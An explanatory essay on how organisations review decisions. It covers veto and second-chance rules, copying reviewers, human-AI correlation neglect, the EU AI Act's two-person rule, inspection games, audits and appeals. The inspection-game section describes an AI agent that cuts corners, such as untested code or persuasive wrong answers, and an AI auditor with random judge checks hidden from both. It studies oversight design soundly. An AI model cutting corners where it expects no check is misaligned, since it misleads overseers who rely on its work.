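To choose between the two forms, the principal only has to consider the projects on which the parties disagree, because both forms give the same result when the parties agree. The parties disagree on 32% of good projects (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 42% of bad ones (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A polyarchy accepts all of these projects, while a hierarchy accepts none.

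Let a be the share of projects that are good, G the gain from approving a good one and L the loss from approving a bad one. If each party approves a share p of good projects and r of bad ones, the polyarchy does better when

a × G × p(1 − p) > (1 − a) × L × r(1 − r)

and the hierarchy does better when the left side is smaller. With the numbers above, the polyarchy wins if a × G is more than about 1.31 times (1 − a) × L. When G and L are equal, this means that at least 57% of projects must be good.

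If good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally, the condition simplifies to 1 − p > r. The polyarchy then does better when each party is more likely to refuse a good project than to approve a bad one. Here those chances are 20% and 30%, so the hierarchy does better.

Stakes are often unequal. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $5,000 when the borrower doesn't. The polyarchy is better only if more than about 87% of applicants would repay. The lender's profit on 1,000 applications, before paying for reviews, would be as follows.

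| | 80% would repay | 90% would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $340,000 | $570,000 |
| Hierarchy | $422,000 | $531,000 |
| Polyarchy | $258,000 | $609,000 |

When 90% of applicants would repay, adding a reviewer with a veto leaves the lender worse off than having no reviewer, even if she is as skilled as the agent, because she refuses too many good borrowers. The type of power also affects how much the reviewer has to read. When 80% would repay, a reviewer with a veto reads the 700 applications that the agent approves. When 90% would repay, a reviewer who gives second chances reads only the 250 that the agent refuses.

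The same rule can also be stated in terms of objections. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if projects go ahead unless both parties object, the parties accept the same projects as a polyarchy would, and if projects go ahead unless either objects, they accept the same ones as a hierarchy would. Using objections changes only what the parties have to tell each other.

### Replacing the decision or asking a third person

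A reviewer who can replace any decision can correct both kinds of error, which a reviewer with either limited power cannot. But if she is no more skilled than the agent and simply substitutes her own judgement for his, she approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, exactly as he would have done alone. His opinion then has no effect on the decision, so the principal gains nothing by paying for both.

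Replacing the agent with the reviewer makes sense when the reviewer is much better. If she approved 95% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, letting her decide alone would beat both the hierarchy and the polyarchy, provided that good and bad projects were equally common and mattered equally.

When the parties have similar skill, the principal can ask a third person to settle their disagreements. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the authors' comparison to committees and weighed the errors against the cost of more evaluations. If the third person is as skilled as the other two and judges independently, the three approve 89.6% of good projects and 21.6% of bad ones. Both rates are better than those of one party alone, which neither two-party rule achieves.

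The lender would then make about $501,000 with 80% good applicants and $698,000 with 90%. However, two people would have to read every application, and a third person would read about one in three. With 80% good applicants, the committee needs 640 more reviews than the hierarchy, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about $123. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

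### When the parties change their standards

So far each party's standards have stayed the same under every rule, but people may adjust them to the rule. In a hierarchy, each party can be lenient because the other also checks. In a polyarchy, nobody checks an approval, and some of the projects that reach each party are ones the other has already refused. Sah and Stiglitz show that both parties should therefore be stricter in a polyarchy.

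This can reverse the earlier result. In one example, good and bad projects matter equally, and each party estimates a project's value with a random error spread evenly over a fixed range. For one size of error, the strictest sensible standard passes half of the good projects and none of the bad ones, while the most lenient passes all of the good projects and half of the bad ones.

If fewer than a third of projects are good, both parties in a polyarchy should be strict, and together they pass 75% of the good projects and no bad ones. The best hierarchy, in which one party is strict and the other lenient, also passes no bad projects but only 50% of the good ones. If more than 60% of projects are good, both parties should be lenient in either structure. Both structures then pass every good project, but the hierarchy passes 25% of the bad ones and the polyarchy passes 75%.

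With fixed standards, a pool of mostly bad projects favours the hierarchy. In this example, the same pool favours the polyarchy because both parties are strict, and two strict parties disagree only about good projects. The hierarchy suits a pool of mostly good projects, where both parties are lenient and disagree only about bad ones. The principal therefore needs to choose the reviewer's power and standard together.

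### When the reviewer copies the agent

The calculations also assume that the agent and the reviewer make mistakes independently. Suppose the reviewer copies the agent half the time and judges for herself the other half. Of 100 bad projects, the agent approves 30. The reviewer approves 15 of these by copying him and 30% of the other 15 on her own judgement, so the hierarchy passes 19.5% of bad projects instead of 9%. It also passes 72% of good projects instead of 64%.

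In a polyarchy, copying reduces the share of good projects approved from 96% to 88% and of bad ones from 51% to 40.5%. Under both rules, copying moves the result halfway back to what the agent would have done alone, so it halves the benefit of having the reviewer without changing which rule is better. Advice can lose its value in the same way. If the agent ignores half of a reviewer's objections at random, 72% of good projects and 19.5% of bad ones go ahead, the same as when a reviewer with a veto copies the agent half the time.

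Copying shows only in how the reviewer treats the agent's mistakes. She approves 65% of the bad projects that he approved, compared with 30% if she always judged for herself. The principal can't detect this from her overall approval rates, because she would still approve 80% of all good projects and 30% of all bad ones. To measure copying, the principal can show projects the agent is known to have wrongly approved to some reviewers with his answer and to others without it.

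The reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent without copying it. Suppose 30% of bad loan applications contain a forgery good enough to fool anyone, and both parties catch all the others. Each approves 30% of bad applications, and so does the hierarchy, because the reviewer misses the same forgeries as the agent. Hiding the agent's answer from the reviewer doesn't help here. The reviewer needs different evidence, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer.

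### Should the reviewer see the agent's answer?

A blind reviewer can't copy the agent, but she has to redo the work from the beginning and can't use what he found. Blindness is also harder to arrange than it sounds, because a reviewer who receives only approvals already knows what the agent decided. The principal therefore has to mix in some cases the agent refused.

For an ideally rational reviewer, seeing the answer can only help, since she knows how much weight to give it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how valuable a second opinion can be, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If their errors are independent, a flag from both raises it to 83.1%.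 But if both always flag the same patients because they rely on the same marks on the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

People often treat such opinions as independent when they aren't, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues model a person who estimates a quantity from several clues and also sees an AI system's estimate. If she already has less than half of the AI system's clues, its estimate improves her own even if she ignores the overlap. If she already has more than half, a weak AI system makes her less accurate because she counts the shared clues twice.

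For example, suppose the reviewer's background knowledge is worth eight clues, she has gathered another eight, and the AI system has four, including three of hers. If she treats its estimate as independent, her average squared error rises by 4%. If she allowed for the overlap correctly, it would fall by about 2%. When three quarters of the AI system's clues are also hers and she treats its estimate as independent, the estimate helps her only if the system has more than eight clues, and by then it would do better without her.

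A principal might therefore prefer a blind review even when the agent's answer contains something new. In the model, an AI system that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person who keeps counting clues twice. As alternatives to removing the person, Amin and colleagues suggest teaching people to allow for the overlap and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to yes-or-no decisions and also considers people who trust the AI system too little. Distrust can protect someone who ignores the overlap. If she fully trusts a weak AI system, it can harm her once the overlap exceeds 50%. If she gives its evidence half the usual weight, that threshold rises to 75%.

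Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI response and could change their answers. In the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after they saw the AI response. They gave the AI evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. Workers who saw answers from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone reached 88.4%. Workers who saw answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8b showed no clear difference in accuracy from Llama alone.

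More trust would have helped in only one of the two cases. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's, based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on each question. It raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Unlike the rule, workers had access to the model's reasoning, which may have helped them reject bad answers from the weaker model.

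The estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, which is too low to test the prediction that a high overlap makes people less accurate. The data suggest that people make some allowance for the overlap, but don't show how much. Every worker also answered before seeing the AI response, so the study can't show whether answering first made a difference.

A possible compromise between blind and informed review is to have the reviewer answer before she sees the agent's answer and reasons. She can't copy the agent in her first answer, and she can use its reasons before giving her final one. The principal can also see where the two disagreed and send those cases to a third person. But the reviewer still does all the work of a blind review.

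Another approach is to separate criticism from the power to decide. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that a scientist's criticism of a paper should not become a recommendation to reject it until someone else has confirmed that the criticism is clear and supported by evidence. They want this check done early because a first judgement can anchor later ones even after it is corrected. They doubt that adding more reviewers is enough, since nobody can reliably establish a paper's originality or importance when the decision is due. Their proposal would take more time from reviewers, who are already scarce, and they leave open whether the benefit would justify it.

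### A two-person rule in European law

Businesses often call a requirement for two approvals the four-eyes rule, and researchers have tested it in the laboratory. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies a version of it to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*).

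The AI system is the agent here, and each of the two people has a veto. Article 14 also requires more generally that high-risk systems let the people overseeing them disregard, override or reverse an output, which is closer to a power to replace the decision.

The two-person rule protects people from false matches but can't help find someone the system failed to recognise. If each person confirms 80% of true matches and 30% of false ones, two independent checks confirm 64% of true matches and 9% of false ones. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time, 19.5% of false matches get through. The word "separately" suggests a second signature on the first person's check isn't enough, but the article doesn't say whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion. If both compare the same two photographs, a close lookalike may fool them both.

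The rule does not apply yet. The annotated text of *Article 14* from AI Act Documents gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes the change of date to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

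The two-person requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields a wrongly approved match can lead to arrest or detention, and the severity of that harm is a reason to require both people to agree. An exemption therefore needs a strong justification, such as the harm from rejecting true matches or the delay a second check would cause.

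## Random checks on an agent who can cut corners

So far the agent has made honest mistakes, and the prospect of a review has rarely changed how often he makes them. But many agents can choose how much care to take. A mechanic can sign an inspection form without looking under the car, and an AI system can submit code it hasn't tested. Whether they do depends partly on how likely a check is. The reviewer also responds to how the agent behaves, because checking someone who always does the work properly wastes her time.

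### The inspection game

In the simplest inspection game, the agent either complies or cuts corners, and the reviewer either checks his work or doesn't. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* uses these payoffs for an AI agent and the AI system that audits it:

- The agent receives r_A, unless a check shows that he cut corners, in which case he receives r_M. Cutting corners also brings him an extra gain Ω, even if the reviewer catches him.
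- The reviewer receives r_catch each time she catches the agent and pays r_audit for each check. If she checks an agent who complied, she pays a further r_fp.

Ω represents the time the mechanic saves or, for a language model, the way training can reward a persuasive but wrong answer.

Suppose the agent gains 1 by cutting corners and loses 5 if the reviewer catches him (r_A − r_M = 5). A catch raises the reviewer's payoff by 10, a check lowers it by 1, and r_fp is zero. The table gives the agent's payoff relative to complying and the reviewer's relative to not checking.

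| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | Agent 0, reviewer −1 | Agent 0, reviewer 0 |
| **Agent cuts corners** | Agent −4, reviewer 9 | Agent 1, reviewer 0 |

If the reviewer always checks, the agent complies. Her checks then find nothing and cost 1 each, so she stops. Once she stops, he cuts corners, which makes checking worthwhile again. Game theorists call a pair of definite choices a *pure equilibrium* if neither party could do better by changing only their own choice. In each of the four cells, one party could do better by changing, so there is no pure equilibrium.

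The reviewer and the agent could each settle on a fixed choice only if the payoffs were unusual. If catching the agent were worth less to the reviewer than the effort of a check, she would never check and he would always cut corners. If the penalty for being caught were smaller than the gain from cutting corners, he would cut corners even if she always checked. If he gained nothing by cutting corners, he would comply without checks. If checks took no effort, she could keep checking an agent who always complied.

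### Where the two rates settle

The parties can still reach a balance if each of them mixes the two choices. Suppose the reviewer checks a random share of decisions. By cutting corners the agent gains Ω for certain and risks losing r_A − r_M, so the two options are equally good for him when

review rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M) = 1/5 = 20%

If she checks less often than that, he always cuts corners, and if she checks more often, he never does. The reviewer compares her own options in the same way. If the agent complies with probability p, a check brings her (1 − p) × r_catch − p × r_fp − r_audit on average. This is zero when

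compliance rate = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp) = 9/10 = 90%

When 90% of the work is compliant and the reviewer checks 20% of all work, neither party can gain by changing. This *mixed equilibrium* is the only one in the game. It can occur without anyone choosing at random. For example, in an office of 100 people, 90 might always comply while the other 10 never do.

The remaining 10% is the reviewer's break-even error rate. The agent cuts corners just often enough to make a check barely worth making. He does no better than if he always complied, and the reviewer does no better than if she never checked. Yet in 8% of all decisions, the agent cuts corners and the reviewer doesn't check.

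At the equilibrium, neither of two rational parties has a reason to change its behavior, but parties who learn by trial and error may never reach it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points out that AI systems in training adjust gradually and generally do not converge to the equilibrium. Its training experiment therefore keeps changing the rewards as the two systems adapt.

### Imperfect checks and honest mistakes

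The 20% rate assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If the reviewer catches 80% of cut corners but also wrongly flags 2% of compliant work, the threat to the agent depends on the difference of 78 percentage points. The reviewer would then have to check 20%/0.78, or about 26% of decisions. The required rate rises to about 28% if luck also makes careful work turn out wrong 5% of the time and careless work turn out right 5% of the time.

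Honest mistakes can also restore a pure equilibrium. The agent in the running example is wrong 5% of the time even when he cuts no corners, which is above the office's break-even rate of 4.1%. A reviewer who weighs costs as the office does would therefore check every decision even if she were sure he never cut corners, and a large enough penalty would then make him always comply.

Suppose the agent's honest error rate fell to 1%. Full review would no longer be worthwhile, so the reviewer would check less, and the agent could start cutting corners until his total error rate had climbed back to 4.1%. His greater skill would save the office some reviewing time, but it would not make his work more accurate.

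### The paradox of penalties

The agent's penalty doesn't appear in the formula for compliance. The table shows how changing one payoff at a time affects the example.

| Change | Compliance rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% |
| Penalty doubles from 5 to 10 | 90% | 10% |
| Gain from cutting corners halves | 90% | 10% |
| Reward for a catch doubles | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of a check halves | 95% | 20% |
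| Reviewer pays 1 extra for checking a compliant agent | 82% | 20% |

Doubling the penalty at first makes the agent cut corners less often. The reviewer then finds fewer cut corners and checks less, until the agent's expected penalty for cutting a corner is the same as before. He ends up cutting corners 10% of the time, as he did originally, but she now checks only a tenth of his work, so undetected cut corners rise from 8% to 9% of all decisions.

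The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares a driver deciding whether to speed with someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is the same whatever people do, but the police patrol less when fewer drivers speed. Tsebelis uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather, after the castaway who finds a footprint and realises he is not alone on the island.

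The argument also applies to rewards for good behaviour. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) uses it against the two usual proposals for reducing crime, harsher penalties and better social conditions. In the game, either one reduces policing and leaves the crime rate unchanged. To reduce crime, a government has to change the incentives of the police instead. Tsebelis extends the point to managers, who can use bigger rewards and penalties to monitor their staff less but not to improve their behaviour.

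Tsebelis had little empirical support. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. The review did not show that penalties fail to deter it. Tsebelis also acknowledged that countries may raise penalties because crime has gone up, which would hide a deterrent effect in the statistics.

### Replies to the paradox

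The result applies only to penalties that exceed the gain from cutting corners. If the penalty in the example were 0.8 instead of 5, the agent would always cut corners. Raising it to 5 would lift compliance from zero to 90%, but penalties above 5 would not lift it further.

Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*, debated whether the game is too simple. William Bianco objected that the parties meet many times, so a reviewer who will face the same agent tomorrow may make a check that isn't worthwhile today to keep the agent careful. Peter Ordeshook thought that two players were too few and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis.

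Later work has altered the payoffs or the way people choose. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, broke the payoffs into their components, rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applies evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Andreozzi (2004) disputes even the advice to reward the reviewer, concluding in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* that such rewards increase crime, the opposite of what the table above predicts.

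The paradox also arises only if the reviewer notices the change in behaviour and is free to respond. A reviewer with a fixed quota keeps checking when compliance rises, so a higher penalty can deter the agent. In laboratory inspection games, higher penalties reduce checking, as the theory predicts, but they also reduce cheating more than it predicts.

### Committing to a review rate

If a principal can commit to checking a random 21% of decisions, the agent expects to lose 1.05 by cutting corners and gain only 1, so he always complies. To see what this commitment is worth to her, suppose each cut corner that escapes review reduces her payoff by 10, a catch prevents all of that harm, and each check reduces her payoff by 1.

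| | Compliance rate | Review rate | Principal's cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty 5 | 90% | 20% | 1.00 |
| No commitment, penalty 10 | 90% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Commitment, penalty 5 | 100% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Commitment, penalty 10 | 100% | 11% | 0.11 |

Checking one extra decision in a hundred reduces the reviewer's costs by almost four fifths. Doubling the penalty for cutting corners nearly halves her costs if she can commit to a checking rate. If she can't, her total costs stay the same, because the money she saves on checks equals the extra harm from the cut corners she misses.

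This partly reconciles Tsebelis with the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed crime as a response to the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. Spengler, in a paper on inspection and corruption, summarises Becker's conclusion as a recommendation to combine the maximum penalty with minimum detection. That is good advice for a principal who can fix the chance of detection in advance. Tsebelis argues that police who checked more often than the equilibrium rate would want to check less as soon as drivers stopped speeding, but this rules out the higher rate only if the police are free to lower it.

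Under the 21% policy every check finds nothing, so the principal is tempted to secretly skip them all and save 0.21 per decision. If the agent comes to expect that, he starts cutting corners again. The principal faces the same difficulty as the director in Holmström's problem, who wanted to revise the budget after her department head had revealed what he needed.

A law can keep a principal from cutting back on checks when they find few errors. The Social Security Administration must check half of its approved adult disability claims however many errors it finds, so state examiners have little reason to expect that good work will lead to fewer checks. A principal can also hire a separate monitor and pay her to keep checking.

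A binding rate has to be high enough to deter the agent. If the principal sets it at 19%, he always cuts corners, and her cost jumps to 8.29 per decision. She seldom knows his gain exactly, but a generous margin protects her and adds little to her cost. At a rate of 30%, her cost would be 0.30 per decision, and the checks would still deter him if his gain were nearly 50% larger. In a real office the change would be more gradual, because people differ in what they gain by cutting corners and how much they fear a penalty.

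The agent must also be unable to tell which decisions the reviewer will check, or he will comply only on those. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* proposes a training procedure that prevents this. A judge, who may be a person, reviews every answer that an AI auditor flags as suspicious. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The random draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither the answering AI nor the auditor sees the result.

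Suppose the fixed probability is 10% and the auditor flags 15% of the answers in which the agent cut corners. The judge then sees 23.5% of those answers, which is enough to deter the agent in our example if the judge makes no mistakes. If the auditor stops flagging, the judge sees only 10%. Random checks alone can deter the agent only if their rate is above 20%.

Random checks also let the principal measure quality fairly. The flagged answers are a biased sample, but the principal can correct for this by giving each unflagged answer the judge sees ten times the weight of a flagged one, since it represents ten unflagged answers. This measure still relies on the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong.

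### Checking claims about money

The inspection game treats all decisions alike. But often the agent makes a claim, and the principal can hear it before deciding whether to check it. Economists call this *costly state verification*. They assume in their models that she can commit to her checks in advance, and work out which claims she should promise to check.

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) deals with a person who owes a payment that may depend on his income, which only he knows. The other party can pay to learn the true figure. Both the payments and the rule for checking are binding.

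A lender advances 30 for a project that will earn between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Checking the borrower's accounts costs her 5. All the reports she doesn't check must lead to the same repayment, because otherwise he would choose the report with the lowest one. She therefore asks for a fixed sum, say 40. If he reports earning less than that, she checks and takes whatever there is. He repays 40 in 60% of cases and an average of 20 in the rest, so his average repayment is 32. Checks cost her an average of 2, so on average she gets her 30 back.

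This is an ordinary debt contract, with the check serving as bankruptcy proceedings. The lender checks every report of income below a certain level, because that is where a false claim would save the borrower money. Here too, she has to resist the temptation to skip the check. Nobody lies about a low income because she always checks, so when a low report arrives, she would rather save the 5.

In Townsend's main result, the principal either always checks a given report or never does. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random checks do better. Their model also allows payments, and the principal can commit to a probability of checking.

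Suppose half of all borrowers earn 100 and owe 40, while the other half earn 20 and owe all of it. A high earner who tells the truth keeps 60. If he claims to have earned 20 and nobody checks, he keeps 80. If a check exposes the lie, the lender takes everything. A 25% chance of a check is enough to remove the gain from lying, since a 75% chance of keeping 80 is worth 60. Checking every low report would mean four times as many checks as needed. A borrower who dislikes risk, like those Mookherjee and Png study, would stay honest with an even smaller chance of a check.

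They also found that the principal should reward people whose reports are checked and turn out to be true. Only honest people can receive this reward, so it helps those with low incomes without encouraging others to pretend to have one.

### Checking when payments are impossible

A director usually can't fine a department head for asking for too much, or pay him to ask for less. In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020), Marina Halac and Pierre Yared study a principal under the same constraint. Her agent knows more than she does and always wants somewhat more than is right. She can commit to a set of permitted actions and to a rule about which requests she will check.

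If checks are cheap enough, the reviewer's best policy is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any amount up to the threshold without a check. To get more, he must ask for a check, and he receives exactly the right amount. Suppose the head from Holmström's problem, who always wants 10 more than is right, may spend up to 60 without a check. If the right amount is 55, he takes 60, because a check would leave him with 55. If it is 80, he asks for a check, because he much prefers 80 to 60.

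The average harm under the best cap alone is about 87, measured as before by the squared gap from the right budget. If each check adds 25 to the harm, the best threshold of this kind is only 5. The director then checks nearly every budget, and the average harm, including that from checking, falls to about 24. If each check adds more harm, Halac and Yared show that she may do better by checking only the requests in the middle of the range and letting some larger ones through unchecked.

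Hajiaghayi and colleagues also rule out payments in their model of an agent who proposes one of many options. The principal commits to a rule for what to inspect after each message from the agent, without knowing his preferences. Earlier models of this kind assumed that the agent reported the value of his proposal truthfully. Here he can lie, so the simple rule is to inspect every proposal and accept it only if it is good enough. When consulting the agent is free, the principal can guarantee herself a third of the best achievable result by choosing between this rule and no inspection, or half if every option costs the same to inspect.

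The guaranteed inspection in this rule is the opposite of what Mookherjee and Png recommend, partly because no money is involved. A random check works when a liar has something to lose. An agent with nothing good to propose may as well try a bad proposal whenever there is a chance that the principal won't look, if the worst she can do is turn it down.

### Reviews partway through a project

Sometimes the principal can't check anything until the work is under way. Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, models a funder who supports a project for two periods and sees a good or bad review between them. The researcher knows the project's quality and wants as much money as possible, while the funder wants to match funding to quality in each period. The funder can't use side payments or penalties, but she can commit at the start to how first-period funding will depend on what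 the researcher tells her, and how second-period funding will depend on both that and the review.

Liu solves a case in which every level of quality from 0 to 100 is equally likely and a project's quality equals its percentage chance of a good review, so a project of quality 90 has a 90% chance. The best policy includes these amounts.

| Quality reported | Initial funding | After a good review | After a bad review |
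|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 78 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 90 | 58 | 62 | 22 |

A researcher who claims high quality gets more funding at first but loses more after a bad review, which he will probably get if his project is poor. With these numbers, each researcher expects the same total whatever he reports, so he gains nothing by lying. In Liu's more general model, a good review still never reduces the funding and a bad one never increases it.

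The funder makes better decisions before the review than after it, even though she knows more afterwards. Her average squared error is 533 in the first period and 800 in the second. If she ignored the researcher's claims and used only the review when it arrived, the errors would be 833 and 556. Using the claims therefore lowers the total error by only 4%, and it requires a great deal of self-control. Once a researcher has truthfully reported a quality of 90, the funder knows what the project deserves, but after a bad review she has to give it 22.

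A principal can influence an agent without checking his judgement. In *The Dean and The Chair* (Martellini and Menzio, 2023), a department chair assesses job applicants and is biased against some of them. The dean can't judge quality and can't pay the chair to be fair, but she can commit to a policy that depends on his past decisions. His position becomes more secure each time he hires an applicant he is biased against and less secure each time he turns one down. After enough refusals, he risks losing control of hiring for good.

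The dean's threat to take over hiring makes a biased chair accept some applicants he would otherwise reject, and it works better than a yearly hiring quota. It also punishes a fair chair who gets a run of weak applicants, since the dean can't tell bad luck from bias. If she takes over, she hires everyone who applies, which is worse for her than leaving even a biased chair in charge, so she has to commit to the takeover in advance.

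## Reversals, appeals and requests for review

Random checks fall on good and bad decisions alike. A principal may do better if something about the decision prompts the review. She can re-examine approvals that seem odd, let the losing party appeal, or let the agent ask for help before he acts. Appeals and requests for help give the reviewer knowledge she lacks, but only if the people who have it think it worthwhile to speak up.

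### Reversing decisions that look odd

*A Theory of Claim Resolution* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2019) studies a principal who sees only part of the evidence and cannot commit to a review policy. The agent decides whether a claim is valid. The right answer depends on two facts, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Both parties see the public fact x, but only the agent sees the private fact y. An appeal court, for example, can read the disputed contract but did not watch the witnesses testify.

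The principal wants to approve a claim if x + y is more than 1. She sees x and the agent's decision, then upholds or reverses it. If the outcome is wrong, her loss is the distance between y and her cutoff of 1 − x. The agent's loss is calculated the same way from his own cutoff, and he loses a further k each time she reverses him.

The agent can disagree with the reviewer in several ways. A *zealot* weighs the public fact and the fact only he has seen as she does, but approves too readily. A *timid* agent relies too much on the public fact, and an *overconfident* one relies too much on his private one.

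Suppose a zealot wants to approve whenever x + y is more than b = 0.75, and let k = 0.25. A claim arrives with x = 0.1, which suggests it is probably invalid. The principal would approve it only if y were above 0.9, while the zealot would like to approve it if y were above 0.65. If he used his own cutoff, about 71% of his approvals at this x would be wrong, and she would reverse every approval. If he used hers, she would uphold every approval, and he would then start approving more claims.

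The agent and the reviewer settle in between, as in the inspection game. The agent approves when y is above 0.8. Half of those approvals are right and half are wrong, by equal margins, so the reviewer's average loss is the same whether she upholds or reverses. She reverses 37.5% of them. At y = 0.8, the agent loses 0.15 if he refuses the claim and an average of 0.375 × (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.15 if he approves it, so he has no reason to move his cutoff.

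The paradox of penalties also applies here. If k doubles to 0.5, the agent still approves above 0.8, and the principal's reversal rate falls to 23%. Half of her reversals are wrongful at either value of k, because she can't see y. At x = 0.1, she does no better than she would with no agent, refusing every claim herself.

She benefits from the agent when the public fact is less one-sided. With these numbers, she upholds all his decisions once x is above 0.25. At x = 0.5, the zealot's cutoff for approval is 0.25 and she would have preferred 0.5, so she would have refused a third of the claims he approves. But she can't tell which third, and her loss from reversing all his approvals would be four times her loss from upholding them. The agent therefore has real authority over these claims, although she has promised him nothing. She never reverses his refusals, whatever the value of x, because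 she would also refuse any claim that even a zealot refuses.

### Why overconfidence can be better than timidity

An extremely overconfident agent ignores the public fact and approves whenever y is above 0.5. An extremely timid agent ignores the private fact and approves whenever x is above 0.5. Each disagrees with the principal on a quarter of all claims. The table shows the principal's losses per 1,000 claims, calculated from the model. The milder overconfident agent in the second row gives the public fact an eighth of the weight he gives the private one.

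| Agent | Claims in dispute | Loss if she upholds everything | Loss if she can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot (b = 0.75) | 22% | 26.0 | 20.8 |
| Overconfident | 22% | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| Extremely overconfident | 25% | 41.7 | 10.4 |
| Extremely timid | 25% | 41.7 | 41.7 |

If the reviewer could not reverse decisions, she would prefer the zealot to the overconfident agent and would be indifferent between the two extreme agents. When she can reverse them, she strongly prefers the overconfident agent, because he makes his worst mistakes where she can spot them. When the public fact x is close to 0.5 and gives her little information, his cutoff is close to hers, and his decision reveals something about y. When x is close to 0 or 1, he is often wrong, but she hardly needs him, and she reverses some of his approvals when x is low and some of his refusals when x is high. The timid agent's decisions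 only repeat what she already knows from x, so her loss is the same as if she decided alone.

The model assumes that the principal loses nothing by reversing a decision and knows exactly how the agent is biased, so its estimate of her advantage is optimistic. The 2019 paper, a preliminary draft, proves that the best overconfident agent is better for the principal than a zealot with the same amount of disagreement, but only conjectures that overconfident agents are better than timid ones in general. In the published version, Baker and Kornhauser (2023) still find that a principal who cannot commit leaves a range of claims to the agent. According to the EBSCO database's summary of that version, they now conclude that she prefers an "anti-formalist", their new name for someone who gives private facts too much weight.

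An earlier draft, *Delegation without Commitment* (Baker and Kornhauser 2017), models a principal who doesn't know whether her agent is biased and who delegates to him in two rounds. In the first round she gives him more freedom than she otherwise would, to see what he does with it. A biased agent responds by imitating a conscientious one over some range of claims, so that he will have more freedom later. If his bias stays hidden, she widens his discretion in the second round, and if he reveals it, she cuts his discretion sharply. Routine decisions do little to improve his reputation, because a biased agent would have made them too.

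### Appeals as a way of finding errors

The principal in these models has to guess from the public fact which decisions are wrong, but the person who lost often has a better idea. She knows, for example, whether she has the illness that the examiner doubted, or whether the contractor finished the job. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals let society use this knowledge at little expense, because the higher tribunal hears only the cases brought to it. He also uses this argument to explain why disappointed litigants, rather than the higher tribunal, have the right to start an appeal.

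Suppose that in the office from the running example, 40 of the 50 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 50 of the 950 people with correct ones. The error rate among the 90 appeals is 44%, far above the break-even rate of 4.1%. Reviewing them takes 720 minutes and gains the office 17,560 minutes, compared with 12,456 for reviewing the 200 most doubtful decisions. These figures leave out the time people spend preparing their appeals.

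A fee can discourage appeals against correct decisions. Suppose an agency refuses people a $10,000 benefit. A person it wrongly refused has a 70% chance of winning on appeal, and a person it rightly refused has a 20% chance, because the appeal body also makes mistakes. An appeal is therefore worth $7,000 to the first person and $2,000 to the second. If preparing an appeal costs $1,500, any fee between $500 and $5,500 leads only the wrongly refused person to appeal. Refunding the fee to winners widens that range to between about $625 and $18,300, since the wrongly refused person will probably get it back. Tennis and baseball apply the same idea without money by limiting the number of unsuccessful challenges.

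This sorting fails when people have different amounts at stake. Suppose a non-refundable fee of $3,000 brings the cost of an appeal to $4,500. Someone rightly refused $50,000 will appeal, because a 20% chance of winning is worth $10,000. Someone wrongly refused $5,000 will not, because even a 70% chance is worth only $3,500, less than the appeal costs. A fee that rises with the stakes would help, but not if the wronged person has no savings to pay it.

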